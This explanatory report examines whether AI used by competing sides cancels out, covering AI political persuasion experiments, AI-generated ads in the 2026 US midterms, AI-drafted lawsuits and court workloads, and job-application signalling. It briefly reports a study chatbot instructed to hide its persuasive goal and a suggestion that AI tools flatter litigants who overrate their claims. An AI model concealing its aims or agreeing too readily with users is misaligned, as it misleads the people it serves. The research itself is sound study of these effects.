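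For campaigns, reach may matter more than persuasiveness. If both campaigns use the same AI, which moves everyone it talks to by 13 points, but one talks to 300 of every thousand voters and the other to a different 200, average opinion shifts by 1.3 points towards the campaign with more reach. If each campaign reached 250 voters instead, the average would stay the same, but 500 people would still have changed their views because of which campaign happened to contact them.

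Campaigns differ in how many phone numbers they have, how much money they can spend and how many people already want to hear from them. AI alone does not equalize any of this. Hackenburg and colleagues note that platforms' identity checks may stop automated persuaders from reaching their targets, and that in persuasion at scale, the number of people who see a message can matter more than how convincing it is. They also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals, which would be another way for the odds to change even when both sides use AI.

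### Whether opposite effects subtract

In all of these experiments, each conversation argued for only one side, so the results show how far a single advocate can move someone who hears no reply. Whether the effects cancel out depends on what happens when the other side replies. Older research on framing is more helpful on that question. A frame presents an issue in a way that emphasizes one consideration, such as free speech or public safety in a debate about whether to allow a rally.

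*Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (Chong and Druckman, 2007) tested competing frames on two issues, one of them an extremist group's right to hold a rally. It found that the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it, and that competition changed the influence of frames without eliminating it. So two campaigns of equal volume would not necessarily cancel out if one had stronger arguments. The finding also suggests that flooding voters with weak claims works less well when someone is arguing back. Testing whether this is true of AI would take a new experiment in which the same people talk to an AI for each side, in random order, and researchers check whether their views end up where they began.

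Whether persuasion cancels out also depends on timing, because its effects fade. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. A conversation in early spring would therefore do little to offset one in the last week of October, even if both were equally persuasive on the day. Campaigns have an incentive to concentrate persuasion near the vote, when the other side has the least time to reply. But this fading also makes lock-in unlikely, since an early lead in opinion mostly disappears by itself.

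Elections also depend on turnout, which does not work like opinion. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on the petition's website. The AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first of two experiments and by 19.7 points in the second.

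The versions of the AI that changed opinions the most did not produce the most petition signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst of the eight methods for getting them to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did.

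If voting works the same way, each campaign's AI would mobilize its own inactive supporters, and its effect would depend on how many there are. Suppose one party has 300,000 sympathizers who rarely vote and the other has 200,000. If both use the same AI and it persuades one in twenty of these people to vote, the first party gains 15,000 votes and the second gains 10,000. The first party's net gain of 5,000 votes is enough to decide a close race. However, voting can take much longer than signing a petition, so an AI that gets people to sign may be less effective at getting them to vote.

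Donations can grow on both sides at once. In the fourth experiment of Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Participants were giving away money the researchers had just given them, and four and a half months later neither effect was detectable on a new donation. Still, if AI helps two rival campaigns raise more from their own supporters, both can spend the donors' money on more advertising without either improving its position.

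### The 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 are the best-documented recent case of one-sided AI adoption in politics, although the evidence is about advertisements, which work differently from conversations. In October 2025, Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* predicted that one side, probably the Republicans, would do most of the AI campaigning and that this could give it a systematic advantage. The prediction about who would use AI was right for the ads that researchers could identify.

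*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), a short item on the journalism site Nieman Lab, reported that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads and that spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 election cycle. It credited Loreben Tuquero, a journalist at the Poynter journalism institute. The $187 million is probably a later total from a running count by the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. That count is the only close match for the comparison with 2024, when it found less than $50,000 of such spending.

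The Wesleyan Media Project published its first total in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*. Its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) followed in September. Greenwood (2026) reported the October update in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

| Date in 2026 | AI ads identified | Estimated spending | Republican or conservative share of ads | Reported by |
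|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 70% | Wesleyan Media Project |
| September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | Wesleyan Media Project |
| October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | Greenwood |
| November | Not given | $187 million | 90% | Deck |

The jump from 81% to 90% in four weeks looks odd. Even if every new ad had been Republican, reaching 90% would have taken about 200 more ads, almost doubling the list, while spending rose by little more than a third. The 90% figure may instead be a share of spending, or it may leave out nonpartisan sponsors. "Between 80% and 90%" is safer than either number.

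The dollar figures are estimates by the advertising tracker AdImpact of what sponsors paid to run the ads, not what they spent on AI. Wesleyan's researchers found the ads through disclaimers, news reports and their own monitoring of the visuals. They say their count is too low because much AI use is hard to detect. It probably also misses some kinds of use more than others. A deepfake, a realistic fake video of a real person, is easy to spot when it shows a candidate singing in a dress, as an ad about the Texas Democrat James Talarico did (Tuquero 2026, *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions*), but a script that a consultant drafted with a chatbot leaves no trace. Greenwood cites a survey in which 83% of political professionals used AI at work at least weekly. More Republicans than Democrats reported using it daily, but with AI so common in the profession, adoption behind the scenes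 was probably less one-sided than the ads were.

Republicans then lost races "up and down the ballot" (Javaid 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, NPR). Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most often, won the Texas Senate race. These results don't show that the ads failed or backfired, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Republicans might have lost more without the ads. Campaigns in trouble may also be more willing to try provocative ads, so the ads could be associated with defeat without causing it.

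Unequal spending makes the comparison harder still, because any effect of AI would be mixed up with the effect of buying more airtime. Supporters of Republican Senate candidates spent $267 million on ads of all kinds between September 28 and October 11, and supporters of Democrats spent $196 million, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026). The $187 million spent on AI ads was also less than 3% of all ad spending in the cycle, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

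The same caution applies to claims made before the vote. In a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune (2026), political strategists and experts said the ads appeared effective. To measure the effect, someone would have to make two versions of the same ad, one with AI and one without, and randomly choose which cities saw each.

Even if both parties had used AI equally, it would have changed how they compete through ads less than how they compete through conversations with voters. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans told reporters AI ads were cheaper and easier to make. But AI does not make airtime cheaper, so a campaign still has to pay to show its ads. An ad also delivers the same message to everyone and cannot answer a viewer's objection. A text conversation can respond to objections, and AI removes most of the labour cost that used to limit how many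 conversations a campaign could have.

Unlike ads, AI conversations have no guaranteed audience, because voters must choose to keep texting. An AI that moves people by 13 points but gets only 2% of voters to talk shifts the average by 0.26 points, about as much as an ad that reaches everybody and moves them by a quarter of a point. We can therefore infer little about AI conversations from the success or failure of AI ads in 2026. The experimental results on conversation are most likely to apply to texting. Campaigns already send billions of texts per election cycle, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some now use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters.

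Early adopters may still benefit from 2026 despite the losses. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reported that the data AI companies gathered during this cycle will help them aim future ads at very specific audiences. This could lock in an advantage for one party if only its suppliers have the data, but not if the companies sell the same service to both parties.

### Labels, warnings and the penalty for using AI

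The cancellation argument also assumes that voters will keep reacting to AI persuasion in the same way, but they may learn to resist it. The European Union relies partly on labels, and since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure that people know they are talking to an AI. Just before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested such a label in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In their experiment, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot from a campaign supporting it. Some saw no label, some saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and some saw that label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

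The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points out of 100 without an AI label and by 13.1 with one, so the label made practically no difference. Nearly everyone realized they were talking to an AI, including 98–99% of those who saw no label. When people saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, the shift fell to 6.3 points. Unlike in real life, participants could not skip the conversation, so the experiment does not show how many would have refused to talk to the chatbot after reading its instructions.

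If both campaigns have to disclose their intentions, any gap in how far their AI moves voters should shrink. If one campaign's AI moves people by 12 points and the other's by 8, and disclosure halves both effects, the lead falls from 4 points to 2. The rule therefore helps most when the two sides' AI is unequal. A voluntary rule would have the opposite effect. If two campaigns had identical AI and only one disclosed its intentions, that campaign would move voters by about 6 points and the other by about 13. Few campaigns would volunteer, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

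Warnings from someone other than the campaign avoid this problem. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a short warning before they talked to an AI. It said that AI models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the AI changed people's views 48% less when they had read the warning, which did not significantly reduce their trust in AI generally. In the second experiment, a warning that also told people which side the AI would take worked about as well as the general one, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

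A school, an election office or a phone company could give such a warning without knowing anything about a particular campaign's chatbot, and it would apply to both sides. But the participants read it immediately before the conversation, whereas voters who heard it months earlier may have forgotten it, or may hear it so often that they stop paying attention. The warning could also make people resist accurate information from an AI, and Orchinik and Rand say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning rather than just more sceptical.

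Using AI may also hurt a campaign, whether or not it persuades anyone. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) described campaign outreach on an issue that respondents cared about to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. They varied whether the campaign wanted to inform or to persuade, and whether a human or an AI did the talking. In both countries, people judged the AI version less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to form their own opinions, expected less benefit from it, and trusted the organization behind it less. They also said they would be more likely to avoid campaign contact in future. People disapproved similarly of openly persuasive outreach, even from a human.

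Voters object most strongly to deception. In a survey that Greenwood reports, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. Yet only 27% of the AI ads that Wesleyan had identified by October carried a disclaimer. In the experiment with the chatbot's instructions, the campaign lost standing only when people saw what the chatbot was trying to do. A campaign can therefore avoid much of the penalty if its methods stay hidden.

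Voters' disapproval of AI use hurts a campaign that adopts AI alone, because its rival can present itself as the honest alternative. The effect is weaker when both campaigns use AI, since voters then have no AI-free candidate to prefer. Disapproval that falls equally on both would no longer affect which of them wins, but people would trust both campaigns less and be more likely to avoid the next one that contacts them.

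## Litigation: more work on both sides for the same result

A court has to deal with nearly everything the parties to a lawsuit file, whereas a voter can delete a campaign's text messages. Lawsuits are therefore an obvious place to look for an AI arms race, and American federal courts log every filing, so researchers can check for one.

Courts could receive more paper without an arms race, in which the two sides write more in reply to each other. Cheaper drafting could bring in more disputes. Filings could also get longer because lawyers found more worth saying, and the extra reading would then help the judge decide correctly.

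| What AI causes | Number of cases | Filings per case | Chances in a given case | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More demand | Up | Same | Same | Same |
| Better legal work | Same | Same or up | Shift towards the side that is right | Up |
| Arms race | Same | Up on both sides | Same | Same, or down if the judge skims |

All three can happen at once, and accuracy is the hardest to measure because there is no known correct outcome to compare a lawsuit's result against. Contracts pose the same problem. Curl and colleagues report that merger agreements grew from 35 to 88 single-spaced pages between 1996 and 2016. The legal scholar John Coates considers the extra length a valuable response to new legal risks, while others argue that German contracts work about as well with fewer words.

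### Why cheaper legal work may not make lawsuits cheaper

Litigants pay for the quality of their lawyers relative to the other side's, so Curl and colleagues expect both sides to do more legal work when it gets cheaper, as in the worked example where halving costs doubled the number of pages. They also doubt that lawyers will hold back, since those who bill by the hour earn more by drafting more, and a lawyer can always do more research.

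They describe a further tactic that Tullock's formula leaves out. A litigant can gain without improving its own arguments by making the case more expensive for its opponent, because a party facing higher costs will usually accept a worse settlement.

Suppose a plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning 100, and each side would have to spend 20 to reach a verdict. The plaintiff should accept any offer above 40, and the defendant should pay anything up to 80. If they split the difference, they settle at 60. Suppose the plaintiff then makes demands that raise the defendant's remaining costs to 40. The defendant should pay up to 100, and the midpoint rises to 70, although the evidence is the same. If the defendant retaliates by raising the plaintiff's costs to 40, the plaintiff should accept as little as 20, and the midpoint returns to 60. Each side's remaining costs have doubled, and they will probably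 spend part of that money before they settle.

### Discovery

Discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when the parties must share evidence, offers the best opportunities for this tactic. One side requests documents. The other searches its records, decides which documents fit the request, withholds those that the law protects as confidential, and hands over the rest.

The side that holds the documents knows what is in them and wants to reveal as little as it can, but it has to search them for its opponent at its own expense. The requesting side can exploit this by asking for far more than it needs, which forces the other side to review it all. The side that holds the documents can hand over so much irrelevant material that the important pages are hard to find. Curl and colleagues retell a story from the law professor Charles Yablon about lawyers who printed documents on dark red, foul-smelling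 paper so that their opponents would feel sick while trying to read them.

Digital records could have made all this cheaper, because lawyers can search a database much faster than a room full of boxes. But companies also began to keep far more records, which gave opponents more to ask for. Curl and colleagues give several figures that suggest discovery stayed expensive:

- Discovery accounts for a third to a half of the cost of the lawsuits that use it.
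- Among Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in cases with more than $250,000 in legal fees rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008.
- A trade association of civil defence lawyers estimated that the parties produce more than a thousand pages for every page that someone eventually shows at trial.

Curl and colleagues rightly caution that evidence on discovery is limited and that it is hard to tell what digitization caused. American consumer prices rose by about 25% between 2000 and 2008, so the real increase in the companies' costs was closer to 40% than to the 74% in the raw figures. The average per company may also have risen because companies had more big cases. The figures come from companies and defence lawyers, who are mostly on the side being sued and so have an interest in making discovery look wasteful. Even a thousand pages for each useful one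 may be worthwhile if the useful one is the email that decides the case.

An earlier large improvement in search tools did not make big lawsuits obviously cheap, and AI could repeat the pattern. If it halves the cost of reviewing a document, each request puts half as much pressure on the other side, and a litigant who wants to keep up the pressure can make twice as many requests. Some scholars hope that automatic document-sorting software will eventually fix discovery, but Curl and colleagues note that even those scholars consider this far from guaranteed.

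### More people suing without a lawyer

The clearest change in court records is that a larger share of plaintiffs now file without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million federal civil filings from 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without a lawyer brought 11.33% of the cases filed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% of those filed afterwards. Shah and Levy found almost the same rise, from a long-run average of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Both studies use the same official records, so their agreement confirms the count but adds little evidence about the cause.

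Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, tried to get closer to the cause by using prisoners as a comparison group. About nine in ten prisoners' petitions are filed without a lawyer, and a new filing fee or a court backlog should affect prisoners and other litigants alike. Across 89 federal districts, the share of self-represented cases rose more among other litigants than among prisoners. Relative to 2022, the difference was 0.3 percentage points in 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. Adjusting for a trend that began before AI lowers the last figure to 5.7.

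This method cannot rule out causes that affect only people outside prison. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* proposes two. The first is household debt, which reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025. People who are behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. The second is that federal agencies cut back the lawsuits they brought on the public's behalf, so people may have had to sue for themselves. The biggest jump in self-represented filings came in 2025, after those cuts.

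The debt explanation looks weaker than the one about federal agencies. In the districts that Zhang and colleagues studied, the self-represented share stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from 2005 to 2022, even during the worst recession in decades. Shah and Levy also found that nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, whereas people who fall behind on their debts mostly end up as defendants. The retreat of federal agencies fits both the timing and the large increase in civil rights cases. AI probably explains much of the rise, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the political changes of 2025.

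The text of the complaints adds some support for AI's role. Shah and Levy ran 200 complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026 through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI writing. It flagged 1% of the complaints from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. Georgetown Law objects that nobody had tested the detector on legal writing, but Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints in the sample filed before 2023, which suggests that it rarely mistakes human legal writing for AI writing. It may still miss edited AI text. AI writing may be even more common in state courts, which handle nearly all American cases. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026), Stanford researchers found signs of it in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties, not counting debt collection.

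### More activity in each case

More plaintiffs means more demand for the courts' time, but an arms race would show up inside the cases. Shah and Levy also looked there, using 46 million entries from dockets, the logs in which courts record each motion, reply, order or hearing in a case. They counted the entries in the first 180 days of each case in the 54 federal districts with full records.

| | Before AI | Second quarter of 2025 | Change |
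|---|---|---|---|
| Entries per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 | +38% |
| Entries per case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 | +23% |

Over the same period, the total number of entries from self-represented cases in the average court rose by 158%. Since each case had 1.38 times as many entries, there must have been about 1.87 times as many cases (2.58 / 1.38). So the extra work for courts, which people call an arms race, has so far come more from new cases than from more entries per case.

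The rise per case is large enough to matter, though. Shah and Levy report that cases got busier at the same time whether or not both sides had lawyers, as an arms race would predict, and they mention an arms race as something that may follow. But the increase isn't direct evidence that each side is responding to the other. Docket entries also include the judge's orders, and a two-page notice counts the same as a fifty-page motion. Testing for an arms race would require separating the two sides' filings in each case and checking whether one side writes more after the other starts to use AI.

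The growth was also concentrated in simple kinds of cases, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, where self-represented cases went from 16.4 entries to 24.3. In complex areas such as patents and product liability, they went only from 19.0 to 19.2. AI seems to have made more difference where a litigant mainly has to describe what happened and cite a statute than where the case depends on experts and months of evidence.

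### The same results, or slightly worse

Shah and Levy found that self-represented cases take as long as they used to and end in roughly the same ways. They compared only cases that had had at least 180 days to finish, and looked at how those that did finish in that time turned out:

| Outcome for the self-represented party | Before AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | About 60% | 63% |
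| Settled | About 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Georgetown Law takes the fall in losses and the rise in settlements as a hint that AI may be helping. But dismissals also rose, so the combined share of dismissals and losses fell only from about 79% to 76%. Averages could also stay stable even if AI helps each person argue better, because it might also draw in people with weaker claims.

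Cohen-Sasson tried to separate AI-drafted complaints from the rest, using 12,842 complaints from self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and a mixed category of cases under other federal statutes. Nobody had recorded which plaintiffs used AI, so Cohen-Sasson scored the text on three features that earlier research had linked to AI writing. AI text tends to have sentences of similar length, use certain words unusually often, and repeat itself less than human text. A complaint was flagged as AI-drafted if its average rank across the three features was roughly in the top quarter.

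Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, so the share of flagged complaints means little by itself. Cohen-Sasson measured how far the share rose above its level before AI. It rose 13.9 percentage points among complaints written without a court's printed form, and 4.3 points among those on printed forms, which leave less room for AI prose. The flagged share rose along with estimates of ChatGPT's weekly users.

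Judges dismissed 61.1% of the AI-flagged complaints whose cases had ended, compared with 53.6% of the unflagged ones. The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI may add citations without the plausible facts that federal judges require, lead people to file weaker cases, or agree too readily with users who overrate their claims. On any of these explanations, judges can still recognize weak cases that AI has made look more professional.

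The comparison has two weaknesses. The flag misses plaintiffs who used AI for research or rewrote its draft, and it catches some who naturally write like AI, so each group includes both users and non-users. Flagged complaints are also newer on average, because they became more common each year, and new cases that have already ended usually ended quickly, often by dismissal. This could account for part of the 7.5-point gap. The win rates are even weaker evidence. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, flagged plaintiffs won 6.4% and unflagged plaintiffs won 8.4%, but only 47 of those cases were flagged, so the 6.4% represents three wins.

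### What clients pay

If the argument about relative quality is right, clients with lawyers should see little of the money that AI saves. Zhang and colleagues' figures for 2025 partly fit this. Revenue at the hundred largest American law firms rose 13%, while hours billed at the fifty of those firms with available data rose only 0.1%. The rates they charged rose about 9%.

An arms race is only one possible reason. Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that publishes legal-AI benchmarks, propose another. In their account, AI makes inexpensive firms better, so clients move their routine work there. The top firms keep the clients and cases for which price matters least, so they can charge more while doing a smaller share of the work. Midsize firms did grow faster, with about 5% more hours in the second half of 2025, but clients had begun moving work to cheaper firms long before AI. These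 firms also do a lot of work unrelated to lawsuits, so the 13% doesn't measure how much more litigants are paying for the same result.

Lawyers may be producing more even though their hours are flat. If AI lets a lawyer draft twice as fast, the same hours could yield twice as many pages, as in the model where both sides write more and spend the same. The busier dockets in cases with lawyers are consistent with this.

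### The burden on judges

The number of federal judges has barely changed while filings have grown. Only Congress can create new permanent judgeships, and the last broad expansion was in 1990. Self-represented cases also take a disproportionate amount of judges' time, because judges must read these filings charitably and look for a valid claim behind the errors.

Yet cases have not slowed down. Either the courts had some slack, or judges and their staff now spend less time on each filing. The second could make verdicts less accurate without affecting these figures. State courts' experience with debt collection is discouraging. Between 1993 and 2013, as software made it cheap to buy old debts and sue over them, debt collection lawsuits in the United States rose from 1.7 million to about 4 million. Curl and colleagues report that some courts handed the cases to assistants or ran courtrooms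 without a judge.

*Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three Florida appeal judges rebuked a family lawyer in September 2026 for AI-generated "frivolous, scattershot arguments", so the problem isn't limited to people without lawyers. But according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*, a federal magistrate judge named Braswell often finds a self-represented person's arguments easier to follow when AI helped to write them. A longer complaint may therefore take less time to read if it is clearer.

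Courts also face pressure from sources other than AI. The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that a senior magistrate judge expects filings there to double this year, and attributes the increase to petitions from immigration detainees as well as AI-assisted suits.

Hiring enough judges to keep up would be expensive. Curl and colleagues cite law professor Yonathan Arbel's estimate that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by two to five. Arbel calculates that moving all public funding for civil legal aid, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would expand their capacity by 30% at most. Judges could use AI themselves, and *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports that more than 60% of federal judges have tried it. Curl and colleagues think judges should adopt it deliberately, rather than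 because they have to keep up with the lawyers.

### The case for cheap law

The arms-race argument depends on both sides already having lawyers. Many litigants have none, and AI may be the first legal help they have ever had. In the contest formula, a side that makes no effort has no chance of winning, so its first few pages change the odds far more than its opponent's hundredth page.

Zhang and colleagues model this as a choice between hiring a lawyer, going alone and giving up. Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins 60% of the time, while someone who goes alone wins 20% of the time and spends $2,000 worth of effort on drafting. People then give up on claims below $10,000, go alone on claims between $10,000 and $20,000, and hire a lawyer for anything larger. If AI halves the effort of drafting, people go alone on claims between $5,000 and $22,500. Those with claims between $5,000 and $10,000,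 who would have given up, now have a 20% chance of winning. Those with claims between $20,000 and $22,500 save the lawyer's fee, but their chance of winning falls from 60% to 20%.

The evidence suggests that newcomers far outnumber people who dropped their lawyers. Cohen-Sasson found that average quarterly self-represented filings were 55% higher after ChatGPT's release than before, while filings with lawyers were only 3% lower. Of the AI-flagged complaints, 79% came from people new to the sample, compared with 70% of the others. The newcomers are not especially poor, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs who asked the court to waive its fee fell from 42% to 36%. The number asking for a waiver still rose by about 30% because there were so many more plaintiffs.

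It is less clear what the newcomers gain. Levy points out in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that people without lawyers still hardly ever win. Cohen-Sasson finds evidence mainly of access to drafting rather than access to remedies, but notes that a hearing has some value even to people who lose. The best news for the newcomers is the rise in settlements. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy counted about 390 settlements per quarter before AI and more than 900 by mid-2025. But the court records do not show how much was paid. Some of those settlements may be fair payment for good claims, and in others the defendant may have paid only to avoid the cost of fighting.

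So far, AI has helped people who sue more than people who are sued. Shah and Levy found that the yearly number of self-represented plaintiffs in federal court nearly doubled, to about 39,000, while the number of self-represented defendants fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Defendants may need the help more. More than 70% of people sued by debt collectors lose because they never reply, even though many of the claims have no merit and replying is not complicated. The collectors in these cases already benefited from technology, while the defendants did not.

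New York offers such defendants a tick-box form, but one box refers to "laches", the doctrine that a claim can come too late. An AI tool could define the term in a sentence. However, Curl and colleagues explain that state laws against practising law without a licence make it risky to offer such a tool. If defendants began to reply, courts would have many more contested cases, which is work they exist to do. This would not be an arms race, because the defendants' chances would improve.

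Michael Abramowicz, a law professor at George Washington University, makes a different argument for cheap law, which applies even when both sides have lawyers. When legal argument costs less, courts can draw finer distinctions. A rule that gives every tenant with a broken boiler the same rent reduction is crude but cheap to apply. A rule based on how cold the flat became and for how long is fairer, but both sides have to produce evidence about the temperature. If AI makes that evidence and the arguments about it nearly free, the fairer rule becomes affordable. Extra pages that look like escalation might then lead to better decisions.

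The federal data so far give Abramowicz's argument little support. If AI were helping judges see the merits more precisely, one might expect self-represented plaintiffs with more citations to do better, but they do no better or slightly worse. This is a poor test, though, because the argument matters most where capable lawyers on both sides can use AI to develop details that used to be too expensive. Nobody has measured whether the 23% more docket entries in cases with lawyers led to better decisions. Researchers could give several judges the same file, once with short briefs and once with long AI-assisted ones, and compare how often the judges agree. Judges' time would also limit the benefit, because someone still has to read the evidence about the boiler.

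### Rules that cap effort

Courts can limit an arms race by restricting what each side may do, and some have started with individuals. In November 2026 a Florida appeals court barred a disbarred lawyer from filing anything more himself in his case after he allegedly "flooded" the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill, 2026, *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). A month earlier Susan Griffin, a judge on British Columbia's highest court, had warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" for such material (Mach, 2026, *Courts 'cannot provide an unlimited audience' to AI filings*). These bans come after the damage, and a judge has to impose them one person at a time. A ban on AI itself would be hard to enforce and would hurt people who have no other help.

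Page limits apply to everyone in advance, and in the basic contest model they let litigants keep the money that AI saves. In the worked example, AI led each side to write 50 pages instead of 25, while each side's spending stayed at 25. If the court allows only 25 pages each, each side spends 12.5, the odds stay even, and the judge reads as much as before AI.

Page limits can change the odds when the sides are unequal. Before AI, the litigants whose pages cost 2 and 3 would write 12 and 8 pages for a prize of 100, which gave the stronger side a 60% chance. If AI halves both costs and the court allows 12 pages each, both sides will use all 12 and the odds become even. The limit removes an advantage in page count but not in how persuasive each page is. If the side with the truth behind it writes pages that are twice as persuasive, it still wins two cases in three. Litigants may also spend some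 of the savings on extra drafts, though the judge wouldn't have to read those.

Discovery is harder to cap. Federal rules ordinarily limit each side to ten depositions (interviews under oath) and 25 written questions to each opponent, but they set no number for document requests, which only have to be "proportional" to the needs of the case, taking cost into account. Curl and colleagues point out that if documents become cheaper to review, judges may allow more of them. Suppose a judge thinks $50,000 is a reasonable amount to spend on documents in a million-dollar dispute. If AI cuts the cost of reviewing each one from a dollar to ten cents, that budget covers 500,000 documents instead of 50,000. Proportionality therefore limits spending better than it limits volume, and it would save money only if judges lowered the budget as review became cheaper.

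Making the side that asks for documents pay for the search would address the cause more directly, because that side would then pay for its own excessive requests. Federal judges can already order this, though the side that holds the documents usually pays.

It is tempting to think that a general rule that the loser pays both sides' lawyers, as in England, would have the same effect. In the contest model it makes the arms race worse. Let each side spend x₁ and x₂, with side 1's chance of winning equal to its share of the total. Side 1 wins V if it succeeds and pays both bills if it fails, so its expected profit is

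V · x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) · x₂ / (x₁ + x₂) = V · x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₂

When the loser repays all of the winner's costs, spending more doesn't raise a side's expected legal costs in this model. An extra page makes the bill larger if that side loses, but it also makes losing less likely, and the two effects cancel exactly. Each side therefore has a reason to keep spending until its money runs out. If the loser repays only half of the winner's costs, each side spends 50 on a prize of 100, twice as much as when both sides pay their own lawyers. Courts can reduce this spending by refusing to reimburse unreasonable bills.

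Fee shifting can discourage people from bringing weak cases, which matters here because most of the new burden comes from additional cases. But it also deters people of modest means who have good claims, and it has little effect on plaintiffs who have no money to pay the winner. England's loser-pays rule is therefore suited to situations where the problem is too many weak lawsuits between people who can afford to lose.

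Under existing federal rules, judges can also take some of the work away from the parties by appointing a neutral expert whom both sides pay, or a "special master" who supervises discovery. Curl and colleagues favour such steps because hired experts argue for whoever hired them, and each side has a reason to find a more impressive one. A single expert who answers to the court removes that incentive, although each side may still use AI to write longer criticisms of the expert's report.

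## Hiring: when applications stop revealing ability

A judge learns from the arguments in a brief, however much effort went into it, but an employer often learns as much from the fact that an applicant took the trouble to write a cover letter as from what it says. The letter is a costly signal, an action that reveals quality because it is easier for able people than for others. The economist Michael Spence set out the idea in 1973, with education as his main example. If AI makes letters nearly effortless to write, employers can lose this information even though every applicant has the same tool and uses it equally well.

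### A letter that only the able would write

Suppose 100 people apply for a job, 50 able and 50 weaker, and the employer has time to interview 50. Every applicant values an interview at 2 units of effort. Writing a letter tailored to the job takes an able applicant 1 unit, because someone who understands the work quickly sees what to write, and it takes a weaker applicant 3. An able applicant therefore gains 1 by writing, and a weaker one would lose 1. Only the able applicants write letters, so the employer can choose all 50 for interviews without testing anyone.

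Then AI reduces the effort of writing a letter to 0.1 for everybody. All 100 applicants write one, and the employer can do no better than pick 50 of them at random.

| | Letters cost 1 and 3 | Letters cost 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | The 50 able applicants | All 100 |
| Able people interviewed | 50 | 25 |
| Weaker people interviewed | 0 | 25 |
| Total spent on letters | 50 | 10 |
| Average gain, able applicant | 1 | 0.9 |
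| Average gain, weaker applicant | 0 | 0.9 |

The applicants here work less and their odds change, whereas rivals in an arms race work harder and keep the same odds. The applicants' combined gain rises from 50 to 90, but the employer meets half as many able people.

Letters also stop revealing ability if AI cuts the costs of strong and weak applicants in the same proportion. In Tullock's contest, rivals with costs of 1 and 3 win 75% and 25% of the time, and they still do when both costs fall to a tenth. But when writing a letter costs applicants 0.1 and 0.3, both costs are small next to the value of an interview, so everyone writes a letter. The odds in Tullock's contest stay the same because the winner is still chosen in the same way. An employer who knows that letters take little effort has no reason to keep judging them as before.

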